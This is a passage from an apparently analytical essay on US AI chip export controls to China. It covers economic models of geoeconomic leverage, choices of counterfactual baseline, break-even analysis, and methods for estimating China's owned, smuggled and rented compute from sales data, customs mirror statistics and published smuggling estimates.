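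A single control can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a ban cuts Chinese purchases by 300,000 H200s a year and has the consequences shown in the last column, which are all invented.

| Goal | Measure of success | Result of the invented ban |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Whether the restricted country has the capability | Fails: a Chinese developer trains the model anyway |
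| Delay | Months lost, and their value | Succeeds: the model arrives six months later |
| Leverage | Value of the concession obtained | Fails: Beijing offers nothing to have the ban lifted |
| Chips at home | Extra or earlier deliveries to domestic customers | Succeeds: American customers receive 200,000 more chips |

### Why leave it to the government?

Whatever the goal, a government that restricts trade needs to explain why firms left to themselves would do worse. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, builds the explanation from bargaining. Two countries, Sovereign and Adversary, want the same prize, such as control of a territory. Fighting would be costly for both, so they negotiate. Kooi defines a country's resilience as its welfare in a conflict minus its welfare in peace. The figure is normally negative, and it is closer to zero for a country that would lose less. When both countries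 have equal bargaining weight, the model gives:

Sovereign's share in peace = its share after a conflict + ½ × (Sovereign's resilience − Adversary's resilience)

Suppose a conflict would cost Sovereign $100 billion and Adversary $60 billion. Sovereign then settles for a share worth $20 billion less than it would hold after a conflict, because half of (−100 + 60) is −20. If a policy raised Adversary's loss to $80 billion, Sovereign would give up only $10 billion.

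Kooi's case for intervention needs four premises, and each is open to challenge.

The first is that resilience brings bargaining power. A country with less to lose can refuse a bad offer, and its opponent knows this. But Kooi assumes that the two sides always reach a deal, so weakening Adversary never starts a war. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) combines a model of trade with one of diplomatic negotiation, in which trade policy affects the risk of war. If talks can break down, the added risk of war may outweigh the better terms.

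Kooi's second premise is that ordinary economic decisions change resilience. For example, a company that builds a chip factory in Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. The other side adjusts too, but Kooi takes Adversary's investment as given. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) show in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that firms shift production home when they expect a foreign supplier to cut them off, which weakens the threat before anyone has used it.

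The third premise is that private firms make many of these decisions. Kooi treats each firm as too small to affect what governments negotiate, an assumption that fits a cable maker better than Nvidia. A firm of Nvidia's size can foresee that a scandal over its exports will bring tighter rules, so it has some reason to be careful. It can also lobby for looser rules. Clayton and colleagues expect such policies to attract intense lobbying and argue that the people designing them should allow for it.

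Finally, there is no market for geopolitical power, so Kooi counts a firm's effect on it as a security externality. If Nvidia turned down a Chinese order and this strengthened the American position over Taiwan, Nvidia would bear the whole loss of profit while everybody shared the benefit. But the lack of a market does not justify every remedy. Kooi's results favour subsidies over trade restrictions when the concern is too little domestic capacity, because a subsidy acts directly on capacity.

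The model also does not support peacetime chip bans in general. Kooi finds that Sovereign can gain by making trade easier in peace and harder in conflict, since Adversary then has more to lose from a conflict. If Sovereign already bans chip sales in peacetime, it can no longer threaten to cut them off. In the equation above, a peacetime ban improves Sovereign's position only if the chips are worth more to Adversary in a conflict than in peace, perhaps because they would keep running in military data centres after deliveries stopped.

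Suppose a year's chips would add $5 billion to China's welfare in peace and $15 billion in a conflict. Selling them would raise China's resilience by $10 billion and cost the United States $5 billion in the negotiation, which it would have to weigh against the profit on the sale. If the chips instead added $15 billion in peace and $5 billion in a conflict, selling them would improve the American position by $5 billion. Much of the dispute between Huang and those who want to deny China chips is about which case is closer to the truth.

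### Putting security into the objective

Kooi derives the value of security from bargaining. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, published in the journal *Econometrica*, write it directly into each country's welfare:

welfare = U(C) + u(z)

C is what the country's people consume. The list z records how much of each input every industry in the world buys, and u(z) is the value the country places on those purchases for reasons other than consumption, including national security. If a hostile army uses a foreign firm's research, more of that research lowers u. Each firm takes z as given because its own purchases barely change it.

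A dominant country, the "hegemon", can influence foreign firms that buy from its own firms by offering them a contract. The contract carries a joint threat that a customer that cheats one of the hegemon's suppliers will lose all of them. The customer then has more reason not to cheat, so suppliers will sell it more. In return, the hegemon can demand payments or restrict what the customer buys from others. The customer accepts only if the whole contract leaves it at least as well off as refusing.

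The best restriction works like a tax on each purchase. In simplified form, the tax equals the harm to the hegemon from one more unit, divided by the value of having a little more power over that buyer. It is high for very harmful purchases and low where the hegemon has better uses for its limited influence. The harm includes knock-on effects. In the paper's main example, Huawei's network equipment becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. When the United States persuades European firms to drop it, demand also falls in countries the United States cannot pressure, so the tax should be higher than the direct harm alone would justify. Chip export controls may have the opposite effect on adoption, since Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have more reason to write software for Huawei's.

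Clayton and colleagues mention US limits on chip sales to China as an example of their theory but do not estimate u for them. This is a serious gap, because a large enough u will justify any restriction. They acknowledge that governments can disguise protectionism by calling it "strategic", and they cite Nikita Khrushchev's joke that even a button is strategic, because a soldier without one has to hold up his trousers.

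In *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Alekseev and Lin (2025) give the security term more structure for goods with both military and civilian uses, such as semiconductors and drones. They model the armed forces as buyers and let military strength affect national welfare. In Alekseev's summary of the two-country case, the best export tax depends on a trade-off between a good's "military centrality" (roughly, how much it matters to armed forces through the supply chain) and its "distortion centrality" (roughly, how much the tax would distort the economy). An analyst could at least begin to measure both from input-output tables.

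### Compared with what?

The answer depends on which of several counterfactuals the analyst chooses. Suppose Chinese companies obtain 600,000 H100e in a year under a new rule. The figures in this table are invented.

| Comparison | H100e China would obtain | Measured difference | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 2,000,000 | 1,400,000 fewer under the rule | Whether to have controls at all |
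| The previous rule | 800,000 | 200,000 fewer under the rule | Whether to make this change |
| The same rule, perfectly enforced | 250,000 | 350,000 more under the rule | How much to spend on enforcement |

A supporter can truthfully say that controls kept 1.4 million H100 equivalents from China, and a critic can truthfully say that the new rule kept back only 200,000. The analysis goes wrong when it compares the costs of one set of controls with the effects of another, for instance the cost of all the controls since 2022 with the effect of the latest one.

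Free sale is the hardest case to estimate, because nobody has observed it since 2022 and China was already building its own suppliers before then. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a Chinese state fund invested in AMEC, a maker of chipmaking equipment, in 2015, before any serious foreign controls on Chinese chip factories. It also finds that China made its greatest progress in sectors without controls. An analyst who blames the controls for all the growth in Chinese chipmaking since 2022 therefore overstates their cost.

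The previous rule is easier to use as a baseline because data exist for it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule covers rented compute and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The baseline for this rule is what Chinese companies were renting or diverting in those countries before 19 November. Data from the last few months before a rule can mislead, however, because buyers who expect it stock up.

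Perfect enforcement shows what a rule could achieve at most. It flatters the rule if anyone presents it as a forecast.

Rhodium Group compares two possible futures, so it does not have to reconstruct the past. In one, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud firms. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American stock of compute would be in 2030 than the total available to Chinese firms.

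| Growth of Chinese chip production | Renting allowed | Robust controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

The controls appear far more powerful if Chinese production is weak, but this is partly because the measure is a ratio. If we assume for simplicity that the American stock is 100 units in every case, controls cut China's compute from 20 units to about 6 when Chinese production is weak, and from 33 to 20 when it is strong. The amount denied is almost the same, at about 14 and 13 units, but it is 70 per cent of China's compute in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Which figure matters depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep China below a fixed capability, the compute it has left matters most, and 6 units may be below the required amount while 20 units is above it.

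### Whose gains and losses?

Official documents contain little information about costs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 rule, estimates that companies will file 100 more licence applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on paperwork. It does not estimate sales, profits or security benefits. The bureau also did not analyse the effect on small businesses, which was not required because it did not have to invite public comment.

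An analyst who attempts a full account has to decide whose costs and benefits to count. Suppose a control gives the exporting country security worth $12 billion a year and costs its firms $8 billion in profit. The exporter has a net gain of $4 billion. Its allies, whose firms make the memory and manufacture the chips, lose $7 billion in profit and gain $1 billion in security, so the exporter and its allies together are $2 billion worse off. If the restricted country loses another $12 billion because its companies adopt AI more slowly, the world loses $14 billion.

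All of these totals are valid. A US agency would normally count American gains and losses, and an ally that the US asks to join will count its own. The global total could turn positive if the control reduced a danger that everybody shares, such as a war or a catastrophic AI accident. A purely military advantage adds less to the global total, because the other side loses much of the security that one side gains.

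Clayton and colleagues prove a general result about this conflict of interest by comparing the hegemon with an imaginary global planner that has the same powers and limits but cares about every country's welfare. Both would use joint threats fully, because these make contracts more reliable and so allow more trade, but the two would demand different things in return.

The hegemon may demand payments from foreign firms, which the planner never does. Besides transferring money, a payment makes the relationship less valuable to the firm that pays, which gives it less reason to honour its contracts. Suppliers therefore cannot safely sell it as much. The hegemon accepts this loss because it receives the money and others bear much of the damage. Charges on licensed exports, such as the 25 per cent on the H200, can cause the same problem if foreign buyers end up paying them.

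The hegemon and the planner would also restrict different purchases. The hegemon counts effects on its own security and income, including the benefits of moving world prices in its favour and making other countries more dependent on it, whereas the planner counts effects on everyone. The hegemon's best policy is therefore inefficient for the world, even though it involves no mistakes and may correct some real harms. A particular chip control could still benefit the world, but the fact that it is good for the United States is no evidence that it does. Even a dominant country may gain from promising restraint.

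### Break-even analysis

Nobody can reliably price the benefit of preventing a war. Break-even analysis instead calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the control's cost. The required cut in the yearly probability of harm is the control's yearly cost divided by the size of the harm. American agencies have used this method for counter-terrorism rules, whose benefits are similarly hard to price.

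In an invented example, a control costs $10 billion a year and might help prevent a harm of $1 trillion. It would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of the harm by one percentage point, say from 5 per cent to 4, because $10 billion is 1 per cent of $1 trillion. The required reduction would be five points for a harm of $200 billion and a tenth of a point for a harm of $10 trillion.

The method gives people who disagree something definite to argue about, but it replaces uncertainty about the value of the harm with uncertainty about its probability. Officials could not determine from past events whether a chip control cuts the risk by one percentage point or a tenth of one. A reduction of one percentage point may also be impossible, even though it sounds small. If the yearly risk was half a per cent to begin with, removing it entirely would not cover the cost of the control.

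The simple version also assumes that the control prevents the harm, but many chip controls can only postpone it. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, delaying a certain loss of $1 trillion by one year is worth about $29 billion. If the loss has a one-in-five chance of happening, the delay is worth about $6 billion, less than the control costs. The delay is worth more if the exporting country uses the year to build defences that would reduce the harm.

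The probability must also be a net figure. A control that makes one disaster less likely may make another more likely, for example by provoking retaliation or leaving the restricted country with less to lose from a war.

Comparing only totals can also hide waste. Suppose a ban on the most advanced chips costs $2 billion and achieves a reduction of 0.9 percentage points, while restrictions on many lesser products cost another $8 billion and add a reduction of only 0.2 points. The control as a whole passes the test, because its expected benefit is $11 billion and its cost is $10 billion. But dropping the restrictions on lesser products would save $8 billion and reduce the expected benefit by only $2 billion.

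## Counting AI chips, including smuggled and rented ones

Whichever baseline analysts pick, they must estimate how much compute the restricted country has. No public register lists AI chips by country, so researchers infer the figure from company accounts, customs records, indictments and newspaper reports. Chinese companies can buy legally imported, Chinese-made or smuggled chips, or rent chips that stay abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the compute from each of these sources.

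| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The high estimate is 1.4 times the low estimate for legal purchases and seven times the low estimate for smuggled chips. A companion article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is still confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude.

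### From revenue to chips

Nvidia seldom discloses how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which excludes most networking equipment, and subtracts the 1 to 5 per cent it attributes to software and cloud services. It splits the rest between chip models, based mostly on what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to approximate the number sold.

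Suppose Nvidia earned $40 billion from hardware in one quarter. The split in this example is invented but resembles the actual split in early 2025, and the prices are near the middle of Epoch's ranges.

| Model | Revenue (billions) | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $28.0 | $37,000 | 757,000 | 2.3 | 1,740,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $6.8 | $26,000 | 262,000 | 1.0 | 262,000 |
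| H20 | $5.2 | $11,500 | 452,000 | 0.15 | 68,000 |
| Total | $40.0 | | 1,471,000 | | 2,070,000 |

The H20 accounts for 31 per cent of the chips but only 3 per cent of the compute.

Price is the weakest input. Published figures for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a single chip and others are for a chip's share of a complete server. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip server costs 38 per cent more than the eight chips alone. Nvidia sells only some of its chips in complete servers, so the right average is between the single-chip price and the per-chip server price. If the analyst's price is 10 per cent too high, the count will be about 9 per cent too low.

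Figures that Jensen Huang gave in late 2025 provide a check on Epoch's model. He said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and six million Blackwells by October, not counting China. Huang was counting pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so the second figure means three million chips. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its combined total is within about 2 per cent of Huang's, but its Blackwell figure is 15 per cent lower.

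The check is weaker than it looks for the Hoppers because Epoch had raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Higher prices lower the count, so this change produced some of the agreement. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a more independent check, in which Epoch works out the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that its chip counts imply and compares them with industry estimates of supply.

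Epoch uses different methods for other companies' chips. Google buys its chips through the American designer Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. Amazon has disclosed some of its volumes. For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates but has no revenue model to check them against. The missing check matters because Huawei accounts for most of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's table.

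Sales counts also include chips that nobody can use yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installing the chips can take weeks or months more.

The market is also growing so fast that any fixed number soon goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year, but that is for the total stock since 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. At the lower rate, a delivery equal to 10 per cent of one quarter's sales would be only 4 per cent of sales in the same quarter a year later.

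### From sales to countries

Company revenue gives a fairly good estimate of the world total but is a poor guide to where the chips are, because the buyer's head office may be on a different continent. Customs records show where chips were delivered. Epoch's import database, launched in October 2026, combines customs data from around the world with estimates of domestic production. The database relies on Taiwan's near-monopoly of advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

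何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs data are hard to use for counting AI chips because governments designed the product codes long before anyone wanted to count them. Analysts often use code 854231, for processors and controllers, and code 847180, for certain computer units. World Trade Atlas' *ai compute supply chain* cautions that such codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. The error can be large enough to reverse a trend. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* shows that world imports under the processor code fell by 15 per cent in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, as manufacturers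 of other electronics ran down their stocks. Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled over roughly the same period.

When customs codes don't distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, analysts can partly solve the problem by dividing the value of a shipment by the number of units. An ordinary server costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, while one with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand, so a high average price indicates AI hardware.

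A direct count of data centres does not rely on customs codes, but it misses most of the chips. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Coverage of China is especially doubtful. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data on computing clusters, they treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data included only verified systems.

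### When two countries record different trade

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's statistics and an import in the other's. Economists call these mirror statistics. In 2004 Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used them to study tariff evasion by comparing, product by product, the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. The gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, and an extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 per cent more evasion. The link with tax rates made the evidence of evasion persuasive, because freight costs and clerical errors can also cause gaps but would not vary with tax rates.

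Smuggled chips should appear as imports in Chinese records with no matching export elsewhere. Smugglers have to hide the chips from the exporting country, but have less need to hide them in China, where selling chips that America controls is legal. Tariff evasion should leave the opposite pattern, because evaders hide goods from the importing country.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

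The gap could have several innocent causes. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, while exporting countries leave them out, but this typically adds less than a tenth. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but this has little effect on totals over two years. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as parts.

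Trade through third countries is the most serious alternative explanation for the Malaysian gap. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia, where the server was made. The CFR article *China's customs BOP gap is not a customs problem* mentions a similar effect in trade through Hong Kong, which traditionally made American figures for imports from China higher than the exports China reported. The gap could also include ordinary servers, which need no licence.

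Large gaps between two countries' trade records also arise for reasons unrelated to chips. China reported $112 billion more in exports to the United States in 2025 than American customs recorded as imports, according to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026), and tariff evasion is a leading suspected cause. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares that gap with its average before the first trade war in 2018. This is a better test than the size of the gap alone, because permanent differences in record-keeping cancel out. For Malaysia, an analyst could check whether the gap widened after each tightening of the chip rules, and whether it is larger for servers than for goods not subject to export controls.

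Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, made this kind of comparison for Russia after 2022. They found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply as direct exports to Russia fell, and rose most in goods under sanctions. A general rise in those countries' demand would not explain why the increase was concentrated in sanctioned goods. Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade data, so researchers had to rely largely on its partners' records. China still publishes its trade data, but no product code covers only the forbidden chips.

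Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, apply mirror statistics to Taiwan. China reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports Taiwan reports sending to China. The size of this gap proves little, as the article partly acknowledges, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country therefore adds to the gap whether or not the sale is legal. The H200s that Washington licensed would also add to it, because they had to pass through the United States.

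Under the origin rule, Chinese records should count a Taiwanese server that only passed through Malaysia as Taiwanese. The $3.8 billion recorded for Malaysia should therefore consist of servers that Malaysian plants assembled or that importers declared as Malaysian.

The average prices in *No Red Flags* are stronger evidence. In 2026 the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, more than those going to the United States. Shipments of mainly ordinary servers could not average that much. Nanos and colleagues use public trade statistics to estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the detailed data behind these charts, so outsiders cannot check all of the work.

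### Estimating the smuggled total

Trade gaps cover only the routes that leave a record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) instead estimates all the chips that smugglers physically moved into China through the end of 2025. It makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of sales inside China. Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and arrive in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

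The diversion estimate starts from a list of indictments and press investigations alleging that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for 89 per cent of this compute. In the first, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100e. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is about 111,000 H100e.

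Epoch then discounts each case for the chance that the chips never reached China. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips arrived. It takes off about another 20 per cent for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it raises the estimate by dividing it by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered.

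There is no direct evidence on the detection rate. Epoch uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives 10 to 60. A simplified version of the calculation shows that the upper limit affects only the low end of the estimate. It assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, and that 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, which reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 150,000.

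| Detection rate | Total if every allegation counts in full | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25 per cent | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 60 per cent | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 80 per cent | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch's full simulation draws each uncertain number at random many thousands of times. The median for this side is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

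Using a single detection rate assumes that undiscovered smuggling has the same mix of large and small schemes as the smuggling investigators have found. This is doubtful when two huge schemes dominate the list, since a scheme worth billions is harder to hide than one worth a few million. If investigators had found all of the very large schemes but only 10 per cent of the rest, the discounted total would be about 360,000 H100e instead of 1.5 million. But cases take time to become public, and other big schemes from 2025 may still be under investigation.

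The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the US government had blocked the H20. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch scales the result up, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through resellers. The median estimate is roughly 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

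Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because its evidence is firmer. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and a third of the compute in China. At the top of the range, most of the compute in China would be smuggled.

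Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. Five small cases appear on both lists. The overlap may be larger, because the *Financial Times* report of $1 billion in smuggled chips, a major source for the resale estimate, may describe some of the same Supermicro servers as the indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

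### How far the estimates confirm one another

In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It extrapolated from reported cases and modelled both small orders through shell companies and large orders through cloud companies that served as fronts. As a rough check, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. However, several dealers may have advertised the same chips, and the listings show the stock on offer rather than a year's sales.

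ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The comparison below comes from Epoch's report and gives medians.

| | Earlier estimate (chips) | Epoch (chips) | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The groups' estimates differ more on compute than on the number of chips because Epoch assumes that a larger share of the chips were recent models. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 also counts each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as one H100 equivalent, although Epoch estimates that about a third were older A100s. Using Epoch's conversion would lower the total to 415,000.

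The three estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model uses the CNAS assumptions about the number of sellers and how much each sold. All three estimates depend on a few investigations by the same newspapers, and the two later ones also use the Supermicro indictment. When that case became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. If the newspapers missed some kind of smuggling, all three estimates would be too low.

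Customs data provide separate evidence. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponded to about 141,000 H100e. The $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would represent about 180,000 H100e if it consisted entirely of similar servers, or about 90,000 if it consisted entirely of H100 servers costing $280,000 each. Either figure fits well within Epoch's total and makes the bottom of its range a little less likely, provided that most of the gap is AI hardware.

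The 2026 figures point to much more smuggling. At the Supermicro ratio, the $11 billion that Nanos and colleagues identified would be roughly 620,000 H100e. That is nearly as much in one year as Epoch's median for all the years before. They also say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it equals about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which have the compute of 1.7 million H100s. If it covers only the chips, those numbers double. All these estimates are far above Epoch's median, though they include most of another year.

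Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Whether these chips count towards China's compute depends on whether the estimate covers all chips sold or only those in use. The reported number is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia disclosed for the quarter to October.

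### Chips that China uses but does not own

Epoch AI's ownership data credit rented chips to the cloud company, not to the AI developer using them. By this measure OpenAI and Anthropic have very little compute, although they are among the largest users of it. Epoch now has a separate dataset, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that estimates the compute leading developers use for research, training and running models. Epoch's ownership figures for China leave out both rented and smuggled chips.

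The best available estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is ChinaTalk's, at 1.03 million H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known and reported projects, the largest being a cluster that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then added likely amounts at American, European and other Asian data centres, based partly on tender documents, and multiplied the total to allow for unreported projects. As with the detection rate for smuggling, no data determine the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would say.

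In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) finds that the public evidence is consistent with Chinese customers renting anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed the chips that went to China or to companies that do not rent them out, which left 16 million. Subtracting what American AI developers were using left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million. This is all the compute on the commercial market, so Chinese customers could not have rented more. The lower bound comes from reported deals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate, which would put it within ChinaTalk's range.

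Rented compute is not quite as good as owned compute, because the provider or its government can cut it off. ChinaTalk adds that delays over long distances probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented compute for large-scale training. A reader of the article disputed this, and the objection looks right, because the heavy communication in a training run is between chips in the same building, while the customer in China mainly sends instructions and data. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

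An analyst who adds rented chips to a total that includes smuggled ones can easily count some chips twice. A chip that a Singaporean company has installed in Malaysia for a Chinese tenant belongs in the rental total, but it may also enter the smuggling total if investigators cannot find it and presume it was smuggled. It also appears in Malaysia's share of world imports, so adding figures by location to figures by user would count it twice.

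All these rental estimates predate the American rule of November 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Estimates of what Chinese companies rented in the spring may therefore be a poor guide to what they can rent now.

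China's own statistics offer a partial check on estimates of the chips inside the country. Another reader pointed ChinaTalk to a speech in which an official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The total would equal about 800,000 H100s if the official meant 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if the official meant 16-bit ones. The larger number is not far from the 1.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's table, excluding rented chips. It supports that estimate only loosely, because we don't know which operations the official meant or whether the total included smuggled chips.

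### What compute accounts would record

Tom Hwang's proposal for national compute accounts would replace much of this guesswork with regular records. As with any durable good, a country's stock of chips at the end of the year would equal its stock at the start, plus production and imports, minus exports and chips that have worn out. To calculate the compute available to the country's companies, a statistician would start with this stock, add what they rent abroad, and subtract what foreigners rent from them.

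Suppose, using invented figures, that China starts the year with 2 million H100e, makes 500,000, imports 200,000 legally and 600,000 illegally, and retires 100,000. It ends the year with 3.2 million. If Chinese companies rent another million abroad and foreigners rent nothing in China, Chinese companies can use 4.2 million. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have failed, while Epoch assumes that chips last three to six years. This difference in method matters little for now because recent chips make up most of the stock.

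It is hard to measure smuggling by subtracting the chips found in known data centres from all those that manufacturers shipped, because the difference also includes every other error in the counts. SemiAnalysis reasons this way when it says that it has consistently seen more chips leave factories than appear in data centres outside China. An error of 5 per cent in a world stock of 20 million H100e would be 1 million H100e, more than Epoch's median estimate of all smuggling, and Epoch's own count of Blackwells was off by 15 per cent.

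Better counts would therefore need reports on individual chips. CNAS proposed in 2025 that exporters and owners notify the Commerce Department whenever they export, re-export or resell a controlled chip, and the full version of its paper includes a draft regulation. For rented compute, ChinaTalk calls for cloud companies to identify their customers to the government, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Both measures would produce data that researchers cannot now obtain, but both depend on honest answers, and a front company that lies to Nvidia about its customers can also lie to the government.

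CNAS also proposed software that lets the owner of a chip prove it is not in China, which would be harder to fake than a form. The government could check a random sample of exported chips to estimate the share that is unaccounted for. If the owners of 100 chips in a sample of 2,000 could not show where the chips were, the estimate would be about 5 per cent, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Some of the 100 would be broken or in storage rather than in China, but inspectors could follow up that many cases, and the estimate would not depend on an assumed detection rate.

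## Measuring dependence on a supplier

Better chip counts would show how much of a country's compute depends on American suppliers, but not how much the country would lose if those suppliers stopped selling. That loss also depends on what else its companies could buy. Economists combine reliance on a supplier with the available alternatives in measures that improve on Hirschman's index.

### What a cut-off does to costs

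Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, start with a firm that buys an input, such as chips or payment services, from several foreign countries. If one of them stops selling, the cost of the foreign input is multiplied by:

cost factor = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

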